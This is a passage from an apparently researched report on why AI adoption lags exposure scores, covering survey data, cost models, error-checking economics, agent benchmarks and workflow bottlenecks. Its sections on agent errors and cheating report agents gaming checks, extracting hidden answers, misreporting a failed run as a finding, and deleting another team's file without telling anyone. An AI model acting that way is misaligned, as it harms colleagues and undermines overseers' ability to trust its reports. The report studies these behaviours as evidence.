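Most of the apparent conflict therefore arises because some studies compare occupations and others compare workers within an occupation. Researchers can reasonably rely on the better scores to tell whether lawyers use AI more than roofers, but not to tell which lawyers use it. Lindenlaub and colleagues also found only a moderate link between exposure scores and AI use across occupations in a German survey from 2024.

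The machine-learning score from 2018 explains almost none of the variation in generative AI use, but it was designed for a different technology. This result is therefore weak evidence about how well scores designed for LLMs predict use.

The sample can also make a score look like a worse predictor than it is. Adhikari found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.36 between seven exposure measures and occupations' shares of Claude use. Programmers and software developers accounted for more than 13% of that use, a concentration that no score could match. When Adhikari compared only the rankings of occupations, the correlations rose to between 0.49 and 0.64.

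These differences do not fully explain the scores' errors. In the American survey, even the best score leaves nearly half of the variation in AI use between occupations unexplained, and the errors in clerical work are too consistent to be due to chance. Many people expect AI to replace clerical workers first, so a forecast that treats exposure as a stand-in for use is likely to be wrong about the jobs where accuracy matters most.

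The gap between exposure and use could also be large when R-squared is high. If the adoption rate in every occupation were exactly one-tenth of its exposure score, the score would predict adoption perfectly, with an R-squared of 1. But an occupation with 90% of its tasks exposed would have only 9% of its workers using AI.

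## Why would an organisation leave a feasible task to people?

Businesses that do not use AI are more likely to say that it does not apply to their work or that they see no clear return than to cite its price, which they rarely mention. They may still be deterred by other burdens, such as the time it takes to learn a tool or check its output. Economists have tried to estimate these burdens, partly to explain why two jobs with the same exposure score can have very different rates of AI use.

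### The obstacles that businesses report

Among British businesses that did not use AI in early 2026, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return, according to Ingham's account of the government survey. But 67% of businesses that already used AI, and 78% of those planning to adopt it, cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of use cases.

The US Census Bureau has twice added extra questions about AI to its fortnightly business survey, the BTOS. The first time, in a round that ended in February 2024, "not applicable" was the most common obstacle, at 80.9% (Bonney, Breaux and Buffington, 2024). The second time, between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months to choose one or more reasons. These businesses made up 56% of the national total. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina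 Businesses* gives the answers for that state.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of North Carolina businesses without plans |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% |
| Privacy or security concerns | 22% |
| Cost | 7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 6% |

North Carolina is probably fairly representative of the country, because its rates of current and planned AI use are within about one percentage point of the national ones, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. A bigger concern is that the businesses that replied may differ from those that didn't. About 117,000 businesses answered nationally, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a response rate of only about 10%.

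In European data, too, low adoption has become less closely linked over time to cost and to legal and privacy concerns. It has become more closely linked to a lack of expertise, unsuitable data, incompatible systems and doubts about AI's usefulness.

British businesses that have adopted AI and those that haven't may name different obstacles because they are at different stages. A business needs a reason to use AI before it starts looking for people who can work with it, so a manager who sees no return has little cause to notice a skills shortage. Businesses with an obvious use for AI also tend to adopt it, so those that haven't tend to have a weaker case for using it.

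The answers also overlap. The British skills category includes "understanding of use cases", and a manager who lacks that understanding will struggle to make a business case for AI. The breadth of this category may be one reason skills look so much more important in Britain than in North Carolina, where the Census Bureau listed knowledge and skilled workers separately. The Bureau also asked only businesses without plans to use AI. Adopters' answers are better evidence of why businesses use AI for so few tasks than of why other businesses don't use it at all.

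### What "not applicable" can mean

A business that calls AI irrelevant may be right about its work, or it may never have looked for a use. The British figures suggest that many of these businesses could change their answer. Ingham cites calculations by Dwelly, a lettings company developing AI for property management. Dwelly used the government's data to divide businesses into four groups.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
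|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to use AI | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Says AI is not relevant | 51% | 38% |

The share of businesses calling AI irrelevant fell by 13 percentage points in a year, while the share using it rose by 16. The share with no current plans also fell, so businesses did not just move from "not relevant" to "no plans". Unless the two samples differed a lot, many businesses must have changed their minds about whether AI was relevant, even though most of their work can hardly have changed in that time.

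However, the share of non-users who consider AI "not relevant" to their business fell only slightly, from 60% in 2025 (51 out of 85) to 56% in 2026 (38 out of 68). Adoption may have spread first to businesses that were easy to persuade, in which case the remaining ones could take longer.

Some managers who answer "not applicable" are probably thinking only of their main trade. A chatbot cannot repair a roof, but a roofing company also writes quotes and chases unpaid invoices. In the British survey, administration was the most common use of AI, named by 81% of businesses that used or planned to use it, and almost every business has some administration. Yet if the roofer spends an hour a week on paperwork, halving that time may not be worth the trouble of choosing and learning a new tool. "Not applicable" is then a rough judgement that AI is not worth adopting, even though the business did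 not tick "cost".

Adopters' reported results give non-adopters some reason for caution. Half of British adopters said AI had raised productivity overall, though modestly. Costs had fallen at 24% of adopters, risen at 9% and not yet changed at 64%. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. These figures are managers' impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a business without AI is not usually passing up a large and certain saving.

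### When the gain exceeds the cost

Bick and colleagues put this reasoning into a simple model. A worker uses AI for a task if the productivity gain, g, is larger than that worker's cost of adopting it, χ:

g > χ, where χ = μ + ξ + ε

The cost has three parts:

- μ, the task part, is the same for everyone who does the task. It is high if people need a lot of trial and error to get useful results, or if managers do not want confidential data in a chatbot. The time needed to check the output also belongs here, as do legal duties to keep a person involved.
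- ξ, the personal part, follows a worker from task to task. It reflects skills, beliefs, preferences and experience with AI.
- ε, the remainder, is specific to one person doing one task. Some people find AI easier to use for coding than for brainstorming, and others find the reverse.

The gain and the cost have to be in the same units. Suppose AI halves the time needed to write advertisements and to summarise personnel files. Halving the time doubles output per hour, which is a gain of 100%, or g = 1. Both tasks therefore just reach the threshold in the 2023 exposure rubric and get the same score. Personnel files are confidential, so their task cost is higher. With the remainder set to zero, three workers might face these costs:

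| Worker | Personal part (ξ) | Cost for advertisements (μ = 0.2) | Cost for personnel files (μ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced user | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Occasional user | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Reluctant user | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

All three workers use AI for the advertisements, but only the experienced user does so for the personnel files. Adoption is 100% for the advertisements and 33% for the files, although both tasks have the same exposure score. If a better model raised the gain on the files to 1.25, the occasional user would start using it too, and adoption there would double. A modest improvement in AI can therefore increase use sharply if many workers' costs are only slightly above the gain, but it would have no effect if nobody's were.

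The gain also depends on how people do the task now. In the second round of Census questions, 16.1% of US businesses that used AI said it had replaced software or equipment, while 10.1% said it had replaced a task done by an employee. Where older software already does most of a task, AI may add little even if it could do the whole task well, and an exposure score cannot reflect this.

Surveys suggest some personal reasons why workers don't use AI. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup data in which nearly half of the workers who did not use AI had ethical objections to it or concerns about data privacy and security. Others feared that AI would replace them or felt unprepared. An ethical objection applies across a worker's tasks, but a privacy concern could come from a particular task, such as handling medical records. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative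 Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026), adoption costs are highest for lower-skill workers, which could help explain why clerks use AI little despite their high exposure scores.

Using AI may take workers less effort with practice. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-off effort to learn AI on a task where the benefit is clear, then find it easy to try on others. In their data, more experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and people whose work included tasks with high AI use were also more likely to use it for their remaining tasks. If this is right, each worker's use should grow even without better models. However, the average time that workplace users spent with AI each week stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026. This does not rule out learning, because new users may have kept the average down while experienced users spent more time with AI.

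In the model, an exposed task might have a low adoption rate because adopting AI for it is costly, because the people who do it have high personal costs, or because the exposure score overstates the gain. An adoption rate alone is not enough to tell which reason applies.

The model also describes a worker's choice, and the worker who makes the effort to learn to use AI may not be the one who benefits. A clerk who learns to process forms twice as fast may just get more forms. The employer would benefit, but might not know that AI could help. A business deciding whether to give a task to AI also has to compare the cost of the AI with the worker's pay.

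### Comparing AI with a worker's output and pay

Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, built a measure of likely adoption around this comparison. They argue that exposure describes AI's absolute advantage, meaning how well it can do a task. What matters for adoption is its comparative advantage over a particular worker. In simplified form, AI is the better choice when:

AI productivity / AI user cost > worker productivity / wage

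Suppose an office pays two employees €30 an hour each to answer letters. Anna answers 10 an hour and Ben answers 20. Using AI costs €2 per letter, including the subscription and the time staff spend on requests and checks.

- Anna: €30 / 10 = €3.00 per letter
- AI: €2.00 per letter
- Ben: €30 / 20 = €1.50 per letter

The office saves money by using AI for Anna's letters but loses money by using it for Ben's. This is true even though the AI could draft hundreds of letters an hour, far more than either of them. Both employees would have the same exposure score.

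To apply this idea to real jobs, the researchers used DiWaBe 2.0, a representative survey of German employees, linked to data on the workers and their workplaces. According to *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026), the survey collected 9,410 usable interviews between July and December 2024, through interviewers and an online questionnaire. It defined AI broadly, covering tools that process text, speech or images, produce diagnoses or analyses, or interact physically with people, such as collaborative robots. By this definition, 64% of employees used AI, but only 20% used it frequently.

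Lindenlaub and colleagues estimated the three ingredients of their index in different ways:

1. Worker productivity: they estimated how productive workers are at each task relative to their pay.
2. AI productivity: they converted existing exposure scores into estimates of how productive AI is at each task.
3. User cost: they inferred the cost of using AI for each task from how much people used it.

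The resulting index accounted for almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for a model that used exposure alone. The two approaches gave substantially different results for about 30% of workers. If the index is right, forecasts based on exposure alone are misleading for these workers, because they predict AI use where it is not worth the cost or fail to predict it where it is.

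### How much of the better fit is explanation?

The improvement from 14% to almost 60% is impressive, but the index has an advantage over the exposure model because its user costs come from the same kind of information it is used to explain.

Suppose AI is equally productive at two tasks, and so are the workers who do them, but 60% of workers use AI for one task and 10% for the other. The model can fit this gap only if the second task has a higher user cost. It then correctly predicts less AI use for that task, but only because the researchers inferred the cost from the adoption rates. If every occupation had its own user cost, the model could match every adoption rate exactly without explaining why they differ.

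Lindenlaub and colleagues' method is more demanding than that, because they attach the costs to tasks instead of occupations. Secretaries and managers both write letters, so the same cost for that task has to fit both groups' AI use, and the fit could have been poor. A good fit is stronger evidence if the model has few separate costs compared with the number of occupations, and if the index also predicts AI use by workers whose answers did not help to set those costs.

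Even predicting the following year's adoption rates would be a fairly easy test of the model. In the American survey, occupations kept much the same order from one round to the next, so last year's rates alone would probably predict this year's well. A harder test would be to predict which occupations start using a particular kind of AI after a sudden change in one of the model's inputs, such as a large cut in that AI's price.

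Independent estimates of user costs would help even more, because an inferred cost can include almost anything that keeps use low, such as subscription fees, checking time, an employer's ban or a worker's dislike of chatbots. It can also reflect errors in the exposure score. If AI is worse at a task than the score indicates, people will avoid using it for that task, and the inferred user cost will be too high. The evidence is therefore consistent with friction explaining the gap, but an inflated exposure score could also explain it.

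This objection applies less to the worker-productivity estimates, because they compare output with pay and do not come from AI use. They could therefore help explain something that exposure leaves out. The main question is how much of the improvement comes from these estimates, because the rest could come from fitting the inferred costs to the data.

The organisation may also not be the one making the choice. Only about a third of AI users in the German survey said their employer had introduced their main AI tool. The others probably did not weigh AI's cost against their own wages, since a worker who uses a free chatbot saves effort rather than wages. Arntz and colleagues found that AI use depended more on workers' skills than on their workplace or region. Tools introduced by employers came with more frequent use, more training and larger reported productivity gains, but did not increase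 the number of people using AI. A model of what is profitable for a business may fit this pattern by coincidence if the same skills affect both workers' pay and their willingness to experiment.

The index's improvement also looks larger because exposure alone explained so little of the variation in Germany, 14% compared with the index's 60%. In the American survey, the best exposure score explained 53%. The German survey is older and defines AI more broadly, so exposure to language models may be a poor match for what German workers reported. The results are good evidence that exposure needs to be combined with other information, but weaker evidence that adding comparative advantage quadruples how much variation researchers can explain.

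### Estimating the cost directly

Researchers can avoid the circularity by estimating what AI would cost before looking at who uses it. Maja Svanberg and colleagues did this for computer vision, software that interprets images, in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). For each visual task, they estimated how accurate a system would have to be, what it would cost to build and run, and whether the wages saved would exceed that cost. Of the wages US businesses paid for visual tasks that AI could do, only 23% went to tasks that would have been worth automating at the prices of the time.

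One of their examples is a small bakery that could use a camera to check whether its ingredients have gone off. Checking quality takes up about 6% of a baker's work. If the bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, the most it can save is:

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

A purpose-built vision system would cost far more than that. A chain with 500 bakers could save a hundred times as much and might use almost the same software, so the task could be worth automating there. Business size matters because much of the cost is fixed, while the saving grows with the number of people who do the task.

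This result does not apply directly to chatbots. The bakery would have to pay for its own system, while a company such as OpenAI can spread the cost of one language model across millions of customers. A general model that can already recognise mouldy flour would also reduce the bakery's development cost, although the bakery would still need a camera in the right place and a baker who acts on the warning. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that shared services of this kind would make automation worthwhile for more tasks.

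Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) say in *More than Just Plug & Play* that rapidly falling costs are now making AI adoption feasible for most users, but that some firms adopt it much faster than others. In their UK data, which run to 2025, adoption ranged from 24.3% among firms with fewer than 10 employees to 44.4% among those with at least 250. If price had been the main obstacle, cheap subscriptions should have helped small firms most.

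Coyle and colleagues point instead to organisational capital, meaning the management practices and ways of working that a firm has built up. It was more closely associated with AI use than with use of the other technologies they examined. Firms were more likely to use AI if they were good at setting targets or let people outside head office make decisions about product development. These are early results, and well-managed firms may differ in other ways, such as having more educated staff. But they fit the surveys in which few businesses blame cost for not using AI, since a lower price wouldn't give a firm a clearer idea of what it wants AI to do.

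For light use, the purchase price is now a small part of the total cost. The median Ramp customer's monthly AI bill per employee is less than an hour's pay for most US workers. But among the top 1% of spenders, AI can cost as much per employee as a well-paid member of staff. Lower prices have made it easy to try AI on a task, but a business that wants agents to do most of its work still has to consider whether people would be cheaper.

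## How do errors and the cost of checking limit delegation?

AI that costs a dollar per task can still be more expensive than a person who costs $60, because somebody may have to check its output and pay for the mistakes that the check misses. An organisation that hands a task to AI saves money only when:

AI cost + checking cost + expected cost of redoing caught errors + expected loss from missed errors < cost of a person doing the task

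Suppose a firm pays a person $60 to prepare each price quote. AI can prepare one for $1, and checking it costs $15. The AI gets 10% of quotes wrong. The checker catches 80% of the wrong quotes, and a person redoes each of those for $60. The remaining wrong quotes, 2% of the total, reach customers and cost the firm $500 each.

- AI and checking: $1 + $15 = $16
- Redoing caught errors: 0.10 × 0.80 × $60 = $4.80
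- Missed errors: 0.10 × 0.20 × $500 = $10
- Total: $30.80

Delegation roughly halves the cost. But if the firm sells larger orders and a missed error costs $5,000, missed errors add $100 to the cost of each quote instead of $10, bringing the total to $120.80, twice what a person costs. The exposure score is the same in both cases. With these figures, delegation stops saving money once a missed error costs more than $1,960, assuming the firm pays for it.

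The firm could also skip the check, which gives it three options.

| Cost of a missed error | AI, unchecked | AI, checked | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $11.00 | $22.80 | $60 |
| $500 | $51.00 | $30.80 | $60 |
| $5,000 | $501.00 | $120.80 | $60 |

When a missed error costs less than about $250, checking costs more than it saves, so the firm is better off using the AI's quotes unchecked.

These totals assume that people never make mistakes. If 2% of the person's quotes are wrong, nobody checks them, and each error costs $5,000, the cost of using a person rises to $160. The cost of using AI also rises slightly, to $128.80, because a person redoes some of the quotes, but delegation is now cheaper. At a human error rate of 1%, the totals are $110 and $124.80, so the firm should keep the person. The right choice can therefore depend on an error rate that the firm has never measured.

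### Why longer tasks fail more often, and why some short ones do too

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Its chance of completing 50 steps is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, or about 60%

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 95%. A small improvement in each step can therefore make an agent much more useful for long tasks. Agents can also notice and fix some of their mistakes, which this calculation doesn't include.

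METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how AI agents' success changes with the length of a task, defined as the time it takes a person, not the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Agents attempt software tasks, most of which skilled people have also completed. METR then estimates each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it has a given chance of success.

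In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, at 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%. If errors built up at a steady rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 4.7 hours. It was much shorter, so the agent must have been failing at some fairly short tasks for reasons other than a steady build-up of errors. These figures predate a correction to METR's method. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for 50% success.

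METR's method may also overstate human performance. Its human testers sometimes gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time (emptysqua.re, *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*), but METR bases each task's length on successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failed attempts into account and found that AI time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

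Outside software, a task's length can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI agents. The 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents' success did not fall as the projects got longer. The agents still could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they could finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. Employers therefore cannot make delegation safe just by keeping tasks short.

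### What an 80% success rate can mean

Two agents with the same average success rate can need very different amounts of checking. Suppose a consistent agent always completes 80 of an office's 100 tasks and fails at the other 20, while an erratic agent completes each task in four runs out of five. Once the office knows which 80 tasks the consistent agent can do, it can delegate them with little checking, but it has to check everything the erratic agent produces.

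Repeated attempts help only with the erratic agent, because running the consistent agent again changes nothing. If the erratic agent's failures are independent and the office can easily recognise a correct result, running it twice reduces the failure rate from 20% to 4%.

Real agents are a mixture of the two. METR ran GPT-5, a model from 2025, several times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

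An agent's average success rate also does not show whether it can detect its own failures. In the price-quote example, suppose the AI flagged 80% of its errors and never raised a false alarm. The firm could drop the $15 check and pay $15.80 per quote instead of $30.80. But if the AI also flagged 25 correct quotes in every 100, redoing them would add $15 to the average cost per quote and cancel the saving.

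Current agents are not good at judging their own work. The Center for AI Safety found that they tend to be too optimistic about it, and got better results by having a second agent criticise each draft as a demanding client would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more serious failure at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

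### Recent results on realistic work

Researchers and companies have tested agents on several kinds of professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, a set of tasks that take several hours and come from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Epoch tests AI on tasks its staff do and judges it by the standards it applies to staff. OpenAI counts how many research tasks agents complete out of those its staff delegate to them, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the result for tasks that take people two to four hours.

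| Test | Results from | Best result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | September 2026 | 75.5% (Sonnet 5.5) | Score on the benchmark |
| Epoch's staff tasks | October 2026 | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Share of quality criteria met |
| OpenAI's research tasks | November 2026 | 46% | Share of tasks completed |
| Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | 15.8% (Fable 5) | Share of projects at least as good as a professional's |

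The percentages measure different things, so a higher one does not always mean that more of the work can be delegated. Despite Epoch's 65%, Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. The agents did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on work that needed judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test in which those two newer models did not meet the standard for employees either.

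The Remote Labor Index has the strictest standard, and its best score has risen from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Newer models than Fable 5 are now available, so the current rate may well be higher. But a score of 15.8% goes only a little way towards making delegation pay. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $583 each. If a person had to redo every failed project from scratch, trying AI first would save an average of:

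0.158 × $583 ≈ $92

Delegation would be worthwhile only if the AI and the checking together cost less than that. The test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not including the cost of checking the result. A client who knew which projects suited AI could do much better, and a professional might be able to reuse parts of a failed attempt.

Success rates vary just as much between the tasks in OpenAI's 46% average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of AI models but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A manager who knew only the average would delegate too little of the monitoring and too much of the coding.

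Even for an average task, 46% success is too low for work that nobody reviews. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating from METR's results gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

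The 26.7-hour figure was not measured, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models. Staff may also have given agents some impossible tasks. Even so, a thirtyfold gap is a good reason not to use benchmark horizons to decide what to delegate. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

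In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and OpenAI's GDPval, which tests professional tasks. They concluded that the tasks in all three benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could automate a whole profession.

### When agents cheat

Some failures are especially hard to catch because the agent has found a way to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

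The agent cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate, and in 62.8% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so even models from one company can differ greatly. These results are better evidence of which models need closer supervision than of how much cheating an employer should expect, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and everyday work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat.

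In one run, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A manager who checked only the amount of free space would have approved the result, even though the deletion would have harmed the other team.

Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

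### When checking is cheap

Checking can take much less time than doing the work. A computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, and a programmer can run hundreds of tests on a new piece of code in minutes. Developers can use the same automatic checks to train AI, because a program can reward each correct answer. AI therefore tends to improve fastest at work that is already quick to check, so people who delegate this work tend to have fewer errors to fix and spend less time checking. This may help explain why engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

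METR's newest results fit this pattern. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented further tests, including some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

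Automatic checks cover only what somebody thought to test. In one benchmark, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or broke conventions. Agents can also exploit the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A proof checker is much harder to exploit, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

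Other work is hard to check because the checker needs the same skills as the person who would have done it. The task in one Remote Labor Index project was to produce a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking image that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To discover this, the client would have to open the model in design software and know what to look for, and clients often hire a designer because they can't do that.

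An AI checker could save the expert's time, but it may have the same weaknesses as the AI it is checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between them. But the firm could not trust it to approve finished work.

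### What better models will and won't fix

A better model can remove most of the cost of errors without reducing the cost of checking for them. Suppose one reduces the error rate for price quotes from 10% to 1%, and nothing else changes. If a missed error costs $5,000, the total falls from $120.80 to $26.48, and delegation now saves money. If a missed error costs $500, the total falls to $17.48, of which $15 is the cost of checking.

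The firm could stop checking if it knew that the error rate was low enough, but it would have to check a lot of work to find out. If it examined 300 quotes with a check that misses nothing and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. At $15 per quote, that would cost $4,500. A firm that prepares 10,000 quotes a year would soon recover the money, but one that prepares 100 would take years. A firm might also have to repeat the checks whenever it changed models or took on a different kind of work. This part of the friction is therefore greatest for small firms and rare tasks.

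Fewer errors could do more harm if they become harder to spot. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5% but reviewers caught only 40% of errors instead of 80%, missed errors would rise from 2% of quotes to 3%. It is uncertain whether reviewers will get that much worse, but more polished output does need closer checking. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than those of earlier models, and its crudely shaped prongs showed up only on closer examination. The amount of work to check is also growing, and even Anthropic's staff can no longer read everything their agents produce.

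When a quick look is enough to check the output, delegation can follow soon after the model becomes good enough. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A bad chart is usually easy to spot and redo, but a badly planned experiment can look sound until someone who knows how to run one reads the plan closely.

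## How do old systems and fixed workflows slow AI down?

AI can do a task well, at a price that includes checking, and still be of little use to an organisation that has not connected it to the work around that task. Suppose a furniture retailer wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent can already read a complaint and write a sensible reply, but settling the complaint takes more than that:

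- Data: the order is in one system, the delivery photographs are in another, and the customer's earlier complaints are in the inboxes of three employees.
- Permissions: somebody has to decide which records the agent may open and how much money it may refund without asking.
- Links to existing software: the payment system may be too old to accept instructions from another program.
- Know-how: experienced staff know that one warehouse records returns two days late, but nobody has written this down.
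- Redesign: if the agent settles the easy cases, staff receive only the difficult ones, and their targets, shifts and training no longer fit the job.

Exposure scores take none of this into account.

Old systems and fixed workflows may explain why AI use is low for some tasks. Only 11% of people who estimate project costs use AI to do it, although the exposure score predicts 28%. Bick and colleagues suggest that using AI for such work may require access to the organisation's data, further investment or costly reorganisation. They did not ask workers for their reasons, so this is an informed guess.

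*The Orchestration Gap* (2026) argues that automation stalls in complex industries because nothing coordinates their separate systems, not because AI lacks ability. It proposes a software layer that would send each case to the right place, track its progress, block actions that break known constraints, pass some decisions to a person and record everything. The argument is conceptual, and its account of where each industry gets stuck rests on the researchers' judgement.

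Agents seem much easier to use within one team than across several. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations used agents for work with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that crossed teams or ran from end to end.

### When one fast step creates a queue

Reorganisation matters because most tasks depend on other tasks. Suppose an insurer's staff write 10 claims reports a day and a manager can approve 12. If AI doubles the writers' output to 20, the insurer still completes only 12 a day, and the other eight join a growing queue. Doubling the writers' speed has raised finished work by only 20%, and speeding them up further would add only to the queue.

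If one person does every step, that person's time limits output. Suppose a report takes eight hours, including three for drafting. Halving the drafting time cuts the total to 6.5 hours, so the worker can finish 23% more reports. Even if drafting took no time, the gain would be only 60%, because the other five hours of work would remain.

Both calculations treat the steps as separate amounts of work and ignore how well each one is done. But a careless approval can ruin an excellent report, so the quality of one step can change the value of all the others.

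### O-ring automation

Michael Kremer built this idea into an economic model and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, the quality of each task is multiplied by the quality of the others, so one task done badly reduces the value of the whole product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

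In an invented example, a consultant has six hours to research, write and present a report. Each hour spent on a task adds one point to its quality score, and the report is worth $10 times the product of the three scores. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 3, but connecting it to each task costs $200 per report.

- No tasks automated: 2 × 2 × 2 × $10 = $80
- One task automated: 3 × 3 × 3 × $10 − $200 = $70
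- Two tasks automated: 3 × 3 × 6 × $10 − $400 = $140

Automating one task is less profitable than leaving everything to the consultant, but automating two nearly doubles the report's net value. A firm that tried AI on one task at a time would wrongly conclude that AI was not worth using.

The same example can produce a sudden change from a gradual improvement.

| Machine's quality | No tasks automated | One task automated | Two tasks automated |
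|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | $80 | $52 | $70 |
| 3.0 | $80 | $70 | $140 |

The firm should automate nothing when machine quality is 2.8, but two tasks at once when it reaches 3.0. An outside observer would see machines improve for years without affecting the firm, and then see the firm reorganise most of the job.

Gans and Goldfarb also argue that exposure indices overstate how many people AI will displace when tasks depend on each other in this way, because the indices simply add the tasks up. Two of the consultant's three tasks are now automated, so an index would rate the job 67% exposed. But the consultant still works six hours, all of them on the remaining task, and an extra hour would now add $90 to the report's value, up from at most $47 before automation.

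That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the remaining task improves with more time, as a presentation might. Authorising a refund is done no better in six hours than in six minutes, so for work like that the employer may prefer to have fewer staff. The second is that some task remains for a person to do. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats the paper as further evidence that labour's share of income is "unlikely to collapse", but the paper's result on labour income concerns partial automation. In the example, once the machine's quality passes about 6.5, the firm does best to automate the third task too, and the consultant's time adds nothing.

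### What happened when programmers sped up

Software development is a good test of the bottleneck argument because each stage leaves a record. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit and submits one or more commits as a pull request. Colleagues review the pull request before merging it into the shared code, and the team later publishes a release.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that makes business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

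AI may not have caused all of that increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data cannot show whether better AI or something else was responsible. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

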